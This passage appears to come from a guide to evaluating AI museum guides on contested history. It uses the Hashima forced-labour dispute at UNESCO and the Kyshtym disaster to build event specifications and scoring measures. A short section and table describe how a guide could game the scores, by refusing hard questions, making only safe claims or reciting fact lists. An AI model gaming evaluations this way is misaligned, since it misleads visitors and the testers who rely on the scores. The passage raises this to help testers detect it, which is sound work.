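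The dispute ended when Japan's ambassador to UNESCO, Kuni Sato, made a commitment on Japan's behalf. Japan would let visitors understand that in the 1940s many Koreans and others came to some of the sites against their will and were "forced to work under harsh conditions". It would also explain the wartime government's policy of requisition, or compulsory labour under a national law, and take steps to remember the victims, such as opening an information centre. The Committee itself recommended a presentation that would explain the "full history" of each site.

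### How the choice of dates kept out the war

A 2012 brochure promoted the sites as covering the 1850s to 1950, but Japan's nomination two years later stopped at 1910. *Changing politics of East Asian colonial and wartime memory in UNESCO* (Kim and Gordon, 2025) attributes the change to the promoters' desire to tell a tidy story about Japan's early adoption of Western technology and to avoid the war. Japan annexed Korea in 1910, so the nominated period ends just as Koreans come under Japanese rule.

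Four British and Australian heritage specialists who advised Japan reject the idea that the dates are artificial (Cossons, Pearson and colleagues, 2022, *Cover note points for interpretation strategy update*). They see 1910 as the year the industrial powers recognised Japan as one of them, at the Japan-British Exhibition in London. That is a sensible place to end a history of technology, but also a convenient one. An auditor doesn't have to decide which motive mattered more, because visitors learn nothing about the 1940s either way.

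The nomination gave only one paragraph to convict labour, which mine owners used widely in the late 19th century, well inside the chosen period. Under McCullagh's test, which judges an account's fairness against its stated subject, a history of Meiji industry may leave out the 1940s but should cover the convicts. The request for a full history then widened the subject, so Japan could no longer use the dates to justify leaving out the war.

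The chosen period fits Hashima especially badly. Hashima is a small island off Nagasaki, nicknamed Battleship Island for its outline, where Mitsubishi mined coal until 1974. Johnsen (2021) points out in *Katō Kōko's Meiji Industrial Revolution* that the listing covers only the coal mine, while the ruined apartment blocks that attract tourists date from after the Meiji era. More than 1.8 million people visited between 2009 and 2019, and according to Johnsen the visit included nothing about forced labour.

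### What the inspectors found in Tokyo

Japan put its Industrial Heritage Information Centre in Tokyo, although most of the sites are in or near Kyushu, in the south-west. The centre opened to the public in June 2020. Its managing director, Katō Kōko, had led the campaign for the listing and opposed any compromise with South Korea over it. Two of its three zones introduce the sites and the growth of industry up to 1910. The third is a reference room on wartime labour. Asia Economy's *Japan Opens Exhibition Denying Forced Labor on Battleship Island* reported that this room had photographs and testimonies from 36 former islanders.

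A team from UNESCO and ICOMOS inspected the centre from 7 to 9 June 2021. According to the passage Johnsen quotes from its report, the testimonies were all about Hashima and conveyed the message that nobody had been forced to work there, and the measures to explain forced work were "currently insufficient". Asia Economy's *UNESCO World Heritage Committee Warns Japan for Concealing Forced Labor of Koreans* adds that the team found very little material on forced labour and criticised the centre's distance from the sites. The team also compared the centre unfavourably with German sites that cover forced labour.

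The Committee responded in July 2021 with Decision 44 COM 7B.30. It noted "with satisfaction" that Japan had met a number of its commitments, but said it "strongly regrets" that Japan had not fully implemented the earlier decisions. It asked for a new report by December 2022. The table compares the 2015 requirements with the team's conclusions and Japan's answers in that report.

| Requirement of 2015 | The team's conclusion in 2021 | Japan's answer in 2022 |
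|---|---|---|
| Explain the full history of each site | The centre did not give a balanced history that included the victims' perspective | Panels and screens already cover each site's history, and staff will update them as research continues |
| Explain that Koreans and others were forced to work | The testimonies implied that this never happened on Hashima | For Koreans, the phrase means requisition under a law that applied to all Japanese nationals |
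| Explain the policy of requisition | The display gave the impression that workers from other countries counted as Japanese nationals and received the same treatment | The team made a factual error, since Korea was then part of Japan and requisitioned Koreans worked in the same environment as Japanese |
| Remember the victims | The centre had no display that honoured them | "Victims" means anyone who suffered or died in accidents or disasters at work, whatever their origin, and a new section will cover accidents on Hashima |

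Because Japan had given the undertaking, the inspectors could check the exhibition for each item in it, and Japan had to argue either that the item was there or that its wording meant something else. Without the undertaking, the inspectors could have said only that they would have preferred a different exhibition.

However, an official inspection may not show what ordinary visitors are told. *Memories of Bathtubs and Apples* (Dionisio, 2023) describes a public tour in Japanese that Dionisio joined in early 2023. The guide, who had lived on Hashima as a boy, repeatedly called Korean accounts lies. Visitors left with two booklets that made the same case, and the inspection team's report does not mention these booklets. Dionisio concludes that the inspectors received a specially prepared tour in English. This is an inference, but it is a good reason to test an AI guide with ordinary visitors'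 questions, in every language it offers.

### Japan's defence

In its 2022 *State of Conservation Report*, Japan's Cabinet Secretariat maintained that Japan had faithfully carried out the Committee's decisions. It said the centre exhibited only primary sources of clear provenance and testimonies "verified to have a degree of credibility". Panels covered the requisition laws and the wages of requisitioned workers, and visitors could search an archive of official documents, newspapers and interviews. The library also held material that did not necessarily fit the government's view, including books about Chinese captives and notes by a requisitioned Korean worker. In 2020 the Cabinet Secretariat had told UNESCO that the centre respected the spirit of the 2008 ICOMOS charter.

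The Secretariat accepted that mining on Hashima was harsh but had found no credible evidence that it was worse for Koreans. The islanders on its screens described food shortages that everyone shared and recalled miners helping one another escape from underground after an American torpedo attack cut the power. The Secretariat complained that the inspectors had received inaccurate information before their visit and therefore misunderstood requisition.

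Its outside advisers, Cossons and colleagues, agreed, arguing that a full history includes much besides the war. They found it "perhaps telling" that an oral history project had produced no reliable evidence of harsher treatment for conscripted miners. They called the comparison with Nazi Germany false, because working people to death was a policy there, and proposed Britain's "Bevin Boys" as a closer parallel. During the war, Britain sent men to work in the coal mines if their national service numbers ended in a digit drawn at random each month, and imprisoned some who refused.

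This defence is right that an exhibition should check its witnesses and that a history of a coal mine should cover more than six years of war. But the inspectors raised the German sites as examples of how to present forced labour, which doesn't require the crimes to be equal. The British men who had to choose between the mine and prison were also forced to work, so the comparison is a reason to say that both groups were forced, which weakens Japan's case. The two cases also differ because Britain was conscripting men at home, while Japan was taking workers from a colony.

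If "forced to work" means only legal requisition, the account leaves out the five years before September 1944. Japan applied the requisition law in Korea only from that month, and for just seven months by the Secretariat's count. Johnsen describes two earlier phases, "recruitment" from 1939 and "official mediation" from 1942, in which colonial police and officials made refusal very difficult. Kosako Masayuki, a Japanese supervisor on Hashima, told the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* in 1973 that he had rounded up 40 to 50 Koreans from each village he visited.

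The definition also leaves out anyone who was not a Japanese national. An estimated 204 Chinese people worked on Hashima, and in 2007 the Nagasaki District Court recognised Chinese workers at Mitsubishi's mines there and on two nearby islands as forced labourers. The largest camp for Allied prisoners was at the Miike coal mine, another of the listed sites, and Dionisio found no mention of the camp in the centre. The undertaking covered "Koreans and others", but the others are easy to overlook in a dispute between Japan and South Korea. An auditor should take the list of groups from the historical record, because the most prominent complaint may concern only one of them.

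### How testimony can support either side

The guide on Dionisio's tour said that an association of former islanders verified its witnesses by visiting each one three times and accepting the account if it stayed the same. This method tests whether witnesses are consistent, but not whether they were in a position to know what happened. Many of Portelli's steelworkers would have passed even though they gave the wrong year for Luigi Trastulli's death.

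Several of the islanders were children during the war or started work in the mine after it ended. Kobayashi Teruhiko, who rejected the Korean accounts and recalled Korean and Japanese families sharing a bathhouse, was ten in 1945. The only ethnic Korean witness, Suzuki Fumio, was born on the island in 1933 and said he remembered no discrimination. He never went underground in the mine, and his parents had arrived before wartime mobilisation began. His father held a position of authority, and the family got permission to leave after a mine accident.

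Choi Jang-seop was 14 when recruiters took him to Hashima in 1943. He described shifts of more than twelve hours, injury in a cave-in, constant hunger and beatings with a rubber whip. Researchers in Nagasaki had published his testimony by 2016, so the advisers' failure to find contrary evidence is better explained by where the oral history project looked than by an absence of mistreatment. The centre displayed nothing from him or any other mobilised worker.

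Suzuki and Choi could both be telling the truth, because they lived on the same small island under very different conditions. Suzuki's memories are good evidence of how a senior Korean employee's son grew up, but they are little evidence of conditions at the coal face in 1943. Yet the guide used the shared baths as proof that nobody could have mistreated Koreans. A fairer display would put the two accounts together and give each speaker's age, job and date of arrival, and whether they were free to leave. A talking guide could do the same in a sentence or two.

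Critics of the centre could also build a one-sided exhibition. A display containing only accounts like Choi's would omit the Korean families who had settled on the island before the war. It might also omit Lee In-woo, who left Korea in 1944 after recruiters promised good money. Lee described twelve-hour shifts and frequent beatings on Hashima, but said he earned enough for basic necessities.

The death toll needs the same care. Jung reports in *UNESCO urges Japan to recognize Korean victims of forced labor* that between 500 and 800 Koreans were forced to work on Hashima from 1943 to 1945 and that 122 of them died. According to Johnsen, the 122 include all recorded Korean deaths on the island, and researchers have confirmed that 27 of these were wartime forced labourers who died from inhumane treatment and working conditions. The true number may be higher than 27, but a guide should not present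 all 122 as deaths among forced workers.

### Words with legal consequences

Kim and Gordon explain that Japan's negotiators insisted on "forced to work" in the undertaking because "forced labour" has a meaning in international law that could support claims for compensation. The negotiators translated the phrase as *hatarakasareta*, roughly "were made to work". Kishida Fumio, then foreign minister, called a press conference after the listing to say that the phrase did not mean forced labour. In 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ruled that Japanese companies must compensate former workers, partly because it considered Japan's colonial rule illegal.

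A language model that summarises the undertaking could easily treat the two phrases as synonyms. If it writes that Japan admitted to "forced labour", it attributes to Japan a term its negotiators deliberately avoided. If it writes only "requisitioned workers", it adopts the Japanese government's position and omits the admission. The guide should quote the agreed phrase when it reports what Japan said, and use evidence about recruitment, pay, punishment and escape to explain what happened to the workers.

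Searching an exhibition for the right phrase is a poor way to test it, though. Kim and Gordon found "forced to work against their will" on a plaque at the entrance to the Tokyo centre. They also found codes that visitors could scan to read the 2015 statement, but the exhibits inside contradicted it.

Japan's exhibition about the Sado gold mines has nearly the opposite fault. Japan's nomination of the mines covered a period ending in the mid-19th century, again before the war, and ICOMOS recommended covering their "whole history". In 2024 Japan acknowledged that Korean workers at Sado had more dangerous jobs than Japanese workers and worked as many as 28 days a month, and that the authorities imprisoned those they caught escaping. It put these points in an exhibit on the third floor of a museum about two kilometres from the mines, but did not state that the Koreans were forced to work. The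 Tokyo centre would pass a phrase search that the Sado exhibit would fail, even though the Sado exhibit could teach visitors far more about the treatment of Koreans.

### A milder verdict on much the same exhibition

In March 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea met Kishida, by then Japan's prime minister, to repair relations between their countries. That September the Committee no longer expressed regret. It acknowledged "the new set of measures" Japan had taken, stressed that Japan should continue to carry out its commitments, and encouraged more dialogue.

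Kim and Gordon note that the decision did not identify the new measures, and they saw no evidence of a significant change in how Japan interpreted wartime labour. A Korean official told Kim that Japan's delegation had been confident that the improved relations supported its claim of progress. Kim works for South Korea's national commission for UNESCO, so she is not a neutral observer. But Japan's own reports support the finding. In the one it submitted in December 2024, Japan still asserted that all the workers had received equal treatment. The Korea Times' *Korea voices regret after Japan's UNESCO report again fails* (2025) records Seoul's objection.

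South Korea tried to put the matter on the Committee's agenda in July 2025. Japan argued that the 2023 decision required only an update, and that the two countries should settle their disagreement between themselves. In a secret ballot, seven members voted for Japan's amendment to leave the item out, three voted against it, eight abstained, and three cast invalid votes, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea loses Unesco vote to add Japan's Hashima Island* (2025). The vote decided only whether the Committee would discuss the exhibition, so a guide would be wrong to tell visitors that UNESCO had cleared it.

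An auditor can reduce the influence of diplomacy by checking the same items each time and publishing the evidence for each one. If the Committee had done this in 2023, readers could have seen whether the centre had added a Korean miner's testimony or a memorial to the victims. The same practice would help with a talking guide. If its operator kept dated copies of its answers, a later tester could see whether the guide had improved or the earlier tester had been stricter.

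The Committee has since considered the same question at the Sado mines, deciding by consensus on 23 July 2026 that the presentation of their whole history "has shown some progress but remains to be fully developed". *UNESCO review finds Japan's Sado mines follow-up still falls short* (Park, 2026) reports that South Korea's foreign ministry saw the draft decision as confirming its complaints, while Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Kihara Minoru, pointed to its positive remarks. Japan must report again by 1 December 2027, but as Daum's *Unesco panel urges Japan to better reflect forced Korean labor* (2026) notes, it faces no penalty if it ignores the recommendations.

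## Writing the target and scoring a narration

A museum that wants to check its guide the way the inspectors checked the Tokyo centre has to write its own list. This list, called an event specification, states what a faithful narration of one event must include, what it should leave open and what it must keep out. Developers can build a guide from it, and testers can grade the guide's answers against it.

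### What goes into a specification

The first part lists the core facts, each with its evidence. Historians and archivists should supply these. To decide whether a fact belongs, they can write a short account without it and ask what a reader would wrongly believe. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* wrote its reference accounts of disputed events without professional historians, and it acknowledges that its own judgement of what was core affects every score. A specification should therefore record who chose each fact and why.

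The second part lists the open questions and the main positions on each. Historians first sort the disputed claims so that a discredited account is not listed as a position. People who hold each position should then write it in words they accept and give the evidence they rely on.

Testimonies make up the third part. Archives and interviewers supply the recordings, along with each speaker's name, the date and where the speaker was during the event. The speakers or their families decide whether the guide may use the recordings.

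The fourth part covers wording. Translators, the people whose history is being told, and sometimes lawyers can explain why one term is accurate and another is offensive or misleading, as with "forced to work" at Hashima.

The last part lists what the guide must not tell, such as a private tradition or a living person's medical history. Some entries come from the source community and others from privacy law. The specification should describe the kind of material without including it, because a language model that receives a secret may repeat it. It should also give the guide an honest sentence to use instead, such as "The community has chosen not to share this part of the story." Each entry needs a reason, so that a museum's sponsor can't use this part to remove an embarrassing core fact.

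### A specification for the Kyshtym disaster

The Kyshtym disaster of 1957 took place at Mayak, a plant in the Urals that made plutonium for Soviet nuclear weapons. The cooling system failed on an underground tank of liquid radioactive waste, and staff did not repair it. The waste heated up, dried out and exploded on 29 September. The plant's own city, Chelyabinsk-40, did not appear on maps, so the disaster was named after Kyshtym, the nearest town that did.

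*Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth*, a study of people in the same city, describes a contaminated area extending about 300 km north-east. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* reports that 10,200 people were evacuated. The first left within about two weeks and the last after 670 days.

A short specification might look like this.

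| Part | Entry | Evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Core fact 1 | A tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plant in 1957 | The Soviet ministry's inquiry and later studies |
| Core fact 2 | The tank's cooling system had failed and staff had not repaired it | The ministry blamed insufficient cooling, and later experiments confirmed this |
| Core fact 3 | The explosion contaminated land to the north-east | Measurements of the 300 km trace |
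| Core fact 4 | Soviet authorities evacuated about 10,000 people | Estimates run from 10,000 to 12,000 |
| Core fact 5 | They began the evacuation without telling people why | Accounts of the first evacuations, from 6 October |
| Core fact 6 | The Soviet government kept the accident secret for decades | It began releasing documents in 1989 |
| Open question | How many people did the accident kill? Position 1: no reliable total exists. Position 2: at least 200 died of radiation sickness | Doctors can rarely tell a cancer caused by radiation from any other. Historians should trace the figure of 200 before approving the list |
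| Testimony | Zhores Medvedev's account of 1976, and evacuees' memories if they consent | Medvedev, a Soviet dissident, made the disaster widely known in the West. Lev Tumerman, a biophysicist, soon confirmed the core of the account |
| Terms | "Evacuated", not "moved away"; "chemical explosion", not "nuclear explosion" | Officials ordered people out, and the dried waste exploded through a chemical reaction |
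| Must not be told | Names and medical details of patients who have not agreed | Privacy |

The specification also needs a note wherever good sources conflict. The study of teeth reports that about 740 petabecquerels of radioactivity went into the atmosphere. Other accounts give that figure for the whole release and say only about a tenth of it travelled in the plume, while most of the rest settled near the plant. A museum label can omit the number, but a guide answering "How much escaped?" must say which quantity it means.

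Every version should also carry a date, because open questions can later be settled. As late as 1982, Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, issued a report examining claims that a failed weapons test had caused the contamination.

### What each score counts

To score a narration, a tester splits it into claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information. The first measure compares those claims with the evidence in the specification.

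$$\text{Support} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims in the narration}}$$

Support cannot detect an omission, because a fact missing from the text never becomes a claim. Two more measures therefore start from the specification and check which of its contents appear in the text.

$$\text{Core-fact coverage} = \frac{\text{core facts stated}}{\text{core facts listed}}$$

$$\text{Position coverage} = \frac{\text{positions fairly stated}}{\text{positions listed}}$$

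Three further checks concern how the narration presents its claims.

$$\text{Attribution} = \frac{\text{claims credited to the right person or source}}{\text{claims that need a credit}}$$

$$\text{Naming} = \frac{\text{harmful acts stated with the responsible party}}{\text{harmful acts listed whose responsible party is known}}$$

$$\text{Confidence match} = \frac{\text{claims worded as firmly as the evidence allows}}{\text{claims whose evidence the specification grades}}$$

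Memories, opinions and contested explanations need to be credited to a source, but an undisputed date usually doesn't. The naming check catches sentences such as "The cooling system was neglected", which leaves out who neglected it. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* treats euphemism and this kind of passive phrasing as ways of sanitising an event. The confidence check catches claims that are too firm for the evidence, such as "The accident killed 200 people", and claims that are too weak, such as "Some believe a tank exploded".

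### Two museum labels

Suppose a museum asks an AI system for a label about the disaster and receives two drafts. Both are invented for this example. Label A reads:

> On 29 September 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plant in the Urals. The accident contaminated land to the north-east. Workers later dug up contaminated soil and stored it behind fences. In 1968 part of the area became a nature reserve. A monument in Kyshtym honours the people who cleaned up.

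Label B reads:

> On 29 September 1957, a tank holding 100 tonnes of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a plant that made plutonium for nuclear weapons. The tank's cooling system had failed and staff had not repaired it. The explosion contaminated land to the north-east. Over nearly two years, Soviet authorities evacuated about 10,000 people, at first without telling them why. The government kept the accident secret and began releasing documents about it only in 1989.

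Label A makes eight claims: the explosion, its date, the plant's location, the contamination, the digging, the fenced storage, the reserve and the monument. The evidence supports all of them. Label B makes twelve claims, one of which is wrong because the tank held 70 to 80 tonnes of waste.

| Measure | Label A | Label B |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 8 of 8 = 1.00 | 11 of 12 = 0.92 |
| Core-fact coverage | 2 of 6 = 0.33 | 6 of 6 = 1.00 |
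| Naming | 0 of 3 = 0.00 | 3 of 3 = 1.00 |
| Position coverage | 0 of 2 = 0.00 | 0 of 2 = 0.00 |

The three acts under "Naming" are leaving the cooling system unrepaired, evacuating people without an explanation and hiding the accident.

A museum that checked only for support would print Label A. Its visitors would learn that a tank exploded and that workers cleaned up, but not that anyone lost a home or that the government hid the accident. The sentence about the nature reserve is true, but it makes the label more misleading because it presents the reserve as a happy ending, when the Soviet government used it to disguise the contaminated land.

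Label B's error still needs correcting, but that takes one edit, while Label A needs four more core facts. Neither label mentions the death toll, so both score zero for position coverage. The museum could add a sentence about it, or leave the question to a longer text and say so in the specification.

Some failures are much easier to catch. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* describes a model that was asked for a museum label about "a significant industrial accident" in the Soviet Union in 1957. The prompt didn't name Kyshtym, and the model invented a dam breach on 24 August that killed hundreds of people. That label would fail on support and core-fact coverage.

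### How testers extract and check claims

A curator can count the claims in two labels by hand, but checking a guide that gives thousands of answers requires software. Most methods for this descend from *FActScore*, in which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people. Annotators divided each biography into "atomic facts" and checked the relevant ones against Wikipedia. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A biography's score was the share of its facts that Wikipedia supported, which is the support formula above. ChatGPT averaged 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, averaged 71.5%. Those systems are long out of date, but later researchers have kept the design, and *OpenFActScore* (2025) offers an open-source version.

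Min and colleagues set out three assumptions behind the score, and they chose biographies because these satisfy them reasonably well. Contested history strains all three:

- Nobody could reasonably debate whether the source supports a fact. But people could well debate whether an unrepaired cooling system supports the claim that "negligence caused the disaster".
- Every fact matters equally. In Label B, the tank's contents count as much as the cover-up.
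- The sources do not conflict. The accounts of the radioactive release do.

The other main origin is the Attributable to Identified Sources test from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). An annotator first makes sure the statement is understandable, filling in whatever the conversation left unsaid. For example, "They told nobody until 1989" becomes "The Soviet government told nobody about the Mayak explosion until 1989." The annotator then puts "According to this source" in front of the statement and asks whether an ordinary listener would agree. Filling in the context matters for a talking guide because visitors ask follow-up questions, and many of the answers make no sense alone.

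The test measures source faithfulness, so a false claim can pass if the source contains the same error. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to a separate assessment, so the historians who write a specification must vet the evidence before anyone uses it to check claims.

Software usually compares a claim with the evidence by checking for entailment, which means that the claim follows from the evidence. The remedy for a failed claim depends on why it failed. The evidence contradicts "100 tonnes", so the label needs to change. If a label mentions a true detail that the evidence file lacks, it may be better to add a document to the file.

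To measure core-fact coverage, the tester reverses the comparison and asks whether the core fact follows from the narration. For example, "Some residents moved away" does not entail that Soviet authorities evacuated about 10,000 people. Testers should not score by similarity of wording, because "officials explained the evacuation" and "officials never explained the evacuation" use almost the same words but have opposite meanings.

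*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) used entailment to check summaries of medical trials. A small model estimated the probability that the trial record entailed each sentence, and the score was the share of sentences above 0.5. This method takes little compute, but it brings back the problem of sentences that are partly right. Williams also had one annotator grade 51 summaries from 1 to 3 on six qualities. The summaries averaged 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims and 2.71 for avoiding selective reporting, a difference that one overall grade would have hidden.

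Newer methods mostly change how software finds the claims and the evidence. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), FActScore's way of extracting claims suits only biographies. SAFE, a 2024 successor, handles other subjects by rewriting vague references and then discarding claims it classes as irrelevant. Critics found that the last step also discards many verifiable claims. In a history guide, it might discard a sentence about the cover-up because the visitor had asked only what exploded.

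*EAVer* (2026) describes a system that groups related claims and reuses the evidence it finds. The system checks some claims directly and searches for evidence on those where its confidence is lower. The paper also reports a false support rate, which measures how often the checker passes unsupported claims as supported. A museum should watch this rate closely, because these are the errors that reach visitors.

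The choice of extractor can change the score by itself. *Peerify* (2026) tested several models at extracting claims from reviews of scientific papers, using a score that combines how many claims a model finds with how many of its claims are right. GPT-5-mini scored 0.915 and a smaller, cheaper model 0.707, mostly because the smaller model missed more claims. If an extractor missed "100 tonnes" in Label B, the label's support would rise to 11 of 11. Testers cannot fully certify an extractor because, as *PaperTrail* (2026) notes, no reference dataset lists every atomic claim in its texts. Testers who compare two guides should use the same extractor for both and check a sample by hand.

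Splitting a story into claims also loses the order of events. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) rearranged the events in summaries of books and television episodes to suggest a false story, while keeping each event true. They then tested whether automatic checkers scored the honest versions above the misleading ones. FActScore got 50.5, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The best existing checker, a model that read the whole text at once, got 64.2. A label that described the evacuation before the explosion could suggest that Soviet authorities had moved people out in time, even though both events happened. Zheng and colleagues improved on existing claim-by-claim methods by also checking the order of events, and testers of history guides should check it too.

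### Measuring whether an answer covers the reasonable views

Position coverage depends on what counts as stating a position fairly. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets the people who hold a view decide. The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States and gave each three of 60 questions on subjects such as gun control and religion. For each question, participants wrote down their own view, voted on other people's statements and rated how well answers from eight models represented that view. The researchers then grouped participants by their votes and counted a model as covering a group's view if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5.

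$$\text{Viewpoint coverage} = \frac{\text{views whose holders feel represented}}{\text{distinct views found}}$$

The eight models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. Combining the best answers from all eight would have given coverage of only 0.69. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and the questions concern present-day values, so the scores are a poor guide to how a current system handles history. The method still applies, though. For the dispute over the logging town's founding, the tester would ask the manager's descendants, the cabin families and the fishing community whether each could recognise its own view in the answer.

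Poole-Dayan and colleagues also offer a version that weights each view by how many people hold it. In their example about gun control, an answer that covers two of six views scores 0.33 without weights and about 0.66 with them, because most participants hold one of those two views. Weighting by popularity is a poor choice for contested history, where the group that suffered most is often small. A guide could omit the fishing community and its score would barely drop.

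A neutral tone does not guarantee that an answer covers many views. On 15 political questions, the models that people had judged more neutral tended to cover fewer views (a correlation of −0.41). This is weak evidence because it comes from only seven models, but a plausible explanation is that bland answers from the middle avoid offending most people without representing their views.

A system can also raise its coverage by adding views that nobody reasonable holds. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, therefore pair coverage with a second measure, validity. For an event specification it becomes:

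$$\text{Position validity} = \frac{\text{positions in the narration that are on the list}}{\text{all positions in the narration}}$$

Suppose a guide gives both listed positions on the Kyshtym death toll and adds a third, that the accident harmed nobody. Its coverage is 2 of 2, but its validity is 2 of 3. The tester has to merge duplicates on the list before scoring, because if one position appears twice in different words, a guide that states it gets credit twice.

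Two studies suggest further checks. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' answers with claims from real online discussions and found that models covered fewer views once the user had revealed a belief. A tester should therefore ask about the death toll neutrally, and then again as a visitor who is sure that nobody died. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared generated book reviews with human ones and found that models were much better at mentioning the topics people raised than at reproducing whole perspectives. Similarly, a guide that says "the number of deaths is debated" has mentioned the topic without stating either position.

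### Combining the scores or setting minimums

A single number makes guides easy to rank. The usual way to combine support and coverage is the F1 score, an average that falls sharply when either part is low.

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{support} \times \text{coverage}}{\text{support} + \text{coverage}}$$

Label A gets 0.50 and Label B gets 0.96, so the combined score ranks the better label higher. But it can give the same score to labels that fail in very different ways. A label that states all six core facts but has 4 false claims out of 12 scores 0.80, and so does a label that has no false claims but states only four of the six core facts. A museum would want to know which of these two labels it had.

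Scoring a narration depends on using a list of core facts. *FactCorrector* (2026) sets out a common measure of recall that gives credit for any supported facts, core or not, until the text reaches a target number, K.

$$\text{Recall at } K = \min\left(\frac{\text{supported claims}}{K}, 1\right)$$

If K is 8, Label A gets full marks for recall, since its fences and monument count as much as an evacuation. The sanitised label would then again have the higher combined score, at 1.00 against 0.96 for Label B.

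In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) build a list of facts that an answer should include. Software retrieves documents on the subject, extracts their facts and removes duplicates. A language model then rates, from 1 to 5, how relevant each fact is to the question and how central it is to the subject. The highest-rated facts make up the list, and the ratings can serve as weights.

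$$\text{Weighted coverage} = \frac{\text{total weight of the core facts stated}}{\text{total weight of the core facts listed}}$$

The method is a quick way to draft a list for historians to correct. It shouldn't be the final authority on contested events, because a model trained mostly on official accounts may rate the cover-up as a side issue. Weights can also badly distort the score. If the explosion and the contamination each weigh 3 and the other four core facts each weigh 1, Label A's coverage rises from 0.33 to 0.60 with no change to its text.

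Separate minimums are safer than a combined score. For a printed label, the museum can require 1.00 on both support and core-fact coverage, because staff can correct the text before visitors see it. Label B would fail until somebody fixed the tonnage. No developer can promise perfect scores for every answer from a live guide, so the museum might require a stated share of answers to pass and ban a few errors, such as blaming the wrong party for a death. A guide that just misses a minimum will look much worse than one that just passes, so testers should publish the counts as well as the verdict.

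### How length changes the core list

A museum may allow 80 words for a label, 30 for a caption and several minutes for a spoken tour. It would be unreasonable to require every core fact at every length, but a writer who is free to choose what to cut can drop the most embarrassing facts. Whoever writes the specification should therefore write a shorter core list for each format before seeing any drafts, repeating the original test each time by asking what a reader would wrongly believe.

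A tight limit is a weaker excuse than it looks. Here is a caption of 30 words:

> In 1957 a neglected tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak and contaminated land to the north-east. The Soviet government evacuated about 10,000 people and hid the accident for decades.

It states at least four of the six core facts, while Label A states only two and is nearly twice as long. A strict checker might not accept "neglected" as a statement that the cooling system had failed and nobody had repaired it. The missing fact is that officials didn't explain the evacuation, though a visitor could partly guess this from the secrecy.

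In a conversation, a guide can spread the core facts over several answers. Many visitors will ask only one question, though, so the first answer to a broad question like "What happened here?" should cover the short list by itself.

Longer answers are not reliably more complete. Jafari and colleagues compared six small or older models on questions across 38 topics. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the longest answers, with about eight claims for every fact on the reference list. It covered 44.4% of the listed facts, and the evidence supported 28.6% of its claims. GPT-4o mini made about five claims per listed fact. It covered 42.6% of the facts, and the evidence supported 38.6% of its claims.

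### How a system could game each measure

A developer who trains or adjusts a guide to score higher may raise its score without improving its narration. This can happen without dishonesty, because training favours whatever raises the score.

| Measure | How a system could raise it | What a tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Make only a few safe claims, add harmless details or refuse hard questions | Require core-fact coverage, and report refusals |
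| Core-fact coverage | Recite the list, or bury the facts in a very long answer | Limit the length, and check the order of events |
| Position coverage | Include every view, however weak | Report position validity |
| Attribution | Put "according to" before every sentence | Count a hedge on a settled fact as a confidence error |
| Naming | Blame "officials" or "the system" | List which names are precise enough for each act |
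| Confidence match | Leave out anything uncertain | Require position coverage |

Refusals need particular attention because FActScore leaves them out of its average. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT declined to answer for 14.2% of the people it was asked about, and they thought this had probably raised its score. A history guide could also raise its score by declining to discuss massacres.

Visitors and source communities should be able to read the specification, but publishing it also lets a developer train the guide to recite the six Kyshtym facts perfectly while its account of another disaster remains as evasive as Label A. Testers can guard against this by writing specifications for several similar events and keeping some private until the test is over.

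## Choosing the sources, the retrieval method and the voice

An event specification sets out what the guide has to tell visitors. Whether the guide does so depends on choices the builder makes before anyone asks a question: which documents to load, how the software will search them, who will appear to be speaking, and what the guide will do when the documents don't contain an answer.

### What goes into the collection

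A guide that relies on retrieval can retell only what somebody wrote down, kept and indexed. In *Silencing the past*, first published in 1995, the anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot (2015) names four moments at which silences enter history: the making of sources, the making of archives, the making of narratives, and "retrospective significance", when people decide which events mattered.

In the invented logging town, all four disadvantage the fishing community. In 1924 a company clerk wrote down the manager's name, but no official asked for any names at the river mouth. The town archive took in the company's papers and nothing from the fishing families. When a visitor asks about the founder, the search returns the incorporation papers first because they contain the word "founder". If the town holds an anniversary parade every ten years, counting from 1924, most visitors will arrive with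 that date in mind.

Trouillot separates these moments because they need different remedies. One of his subjects is a forgotten colonel of the Haitian Revolution, a former slave whose story he could tell from documents that historians already had. A better search might recover a story like that. The revolution itself, in which enslaved people overthrew French rule, is a harder case. Trouillot argues that Western observers found it unthinkable even as it happened, so their writings treat it as insignificant. A guide that retrieved those writings perfectly would repeat that judgement. Scanning more of them wouldn't help. The builder would need to find other people's sources or have the guide comment on the ones it has.

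Builders have the most control over the making of the archive, since this stage includes digitising, cataloguing and translating. Gaps can arise here without anybody intending them, as they did at the Archives of the European Parliament. The Archives digitised 659,103 pages in 2023, but paper had piled up during the pandemic. EIPA's *Unlocking European Parliament cultural heritage archives* describes a plan to automate the intake of files created digitally, which would free staff to work through the backlog. Until they finish, any assistant built on the collection will cover the digital files better than the paper ones, for reasons unrelated to their importance.

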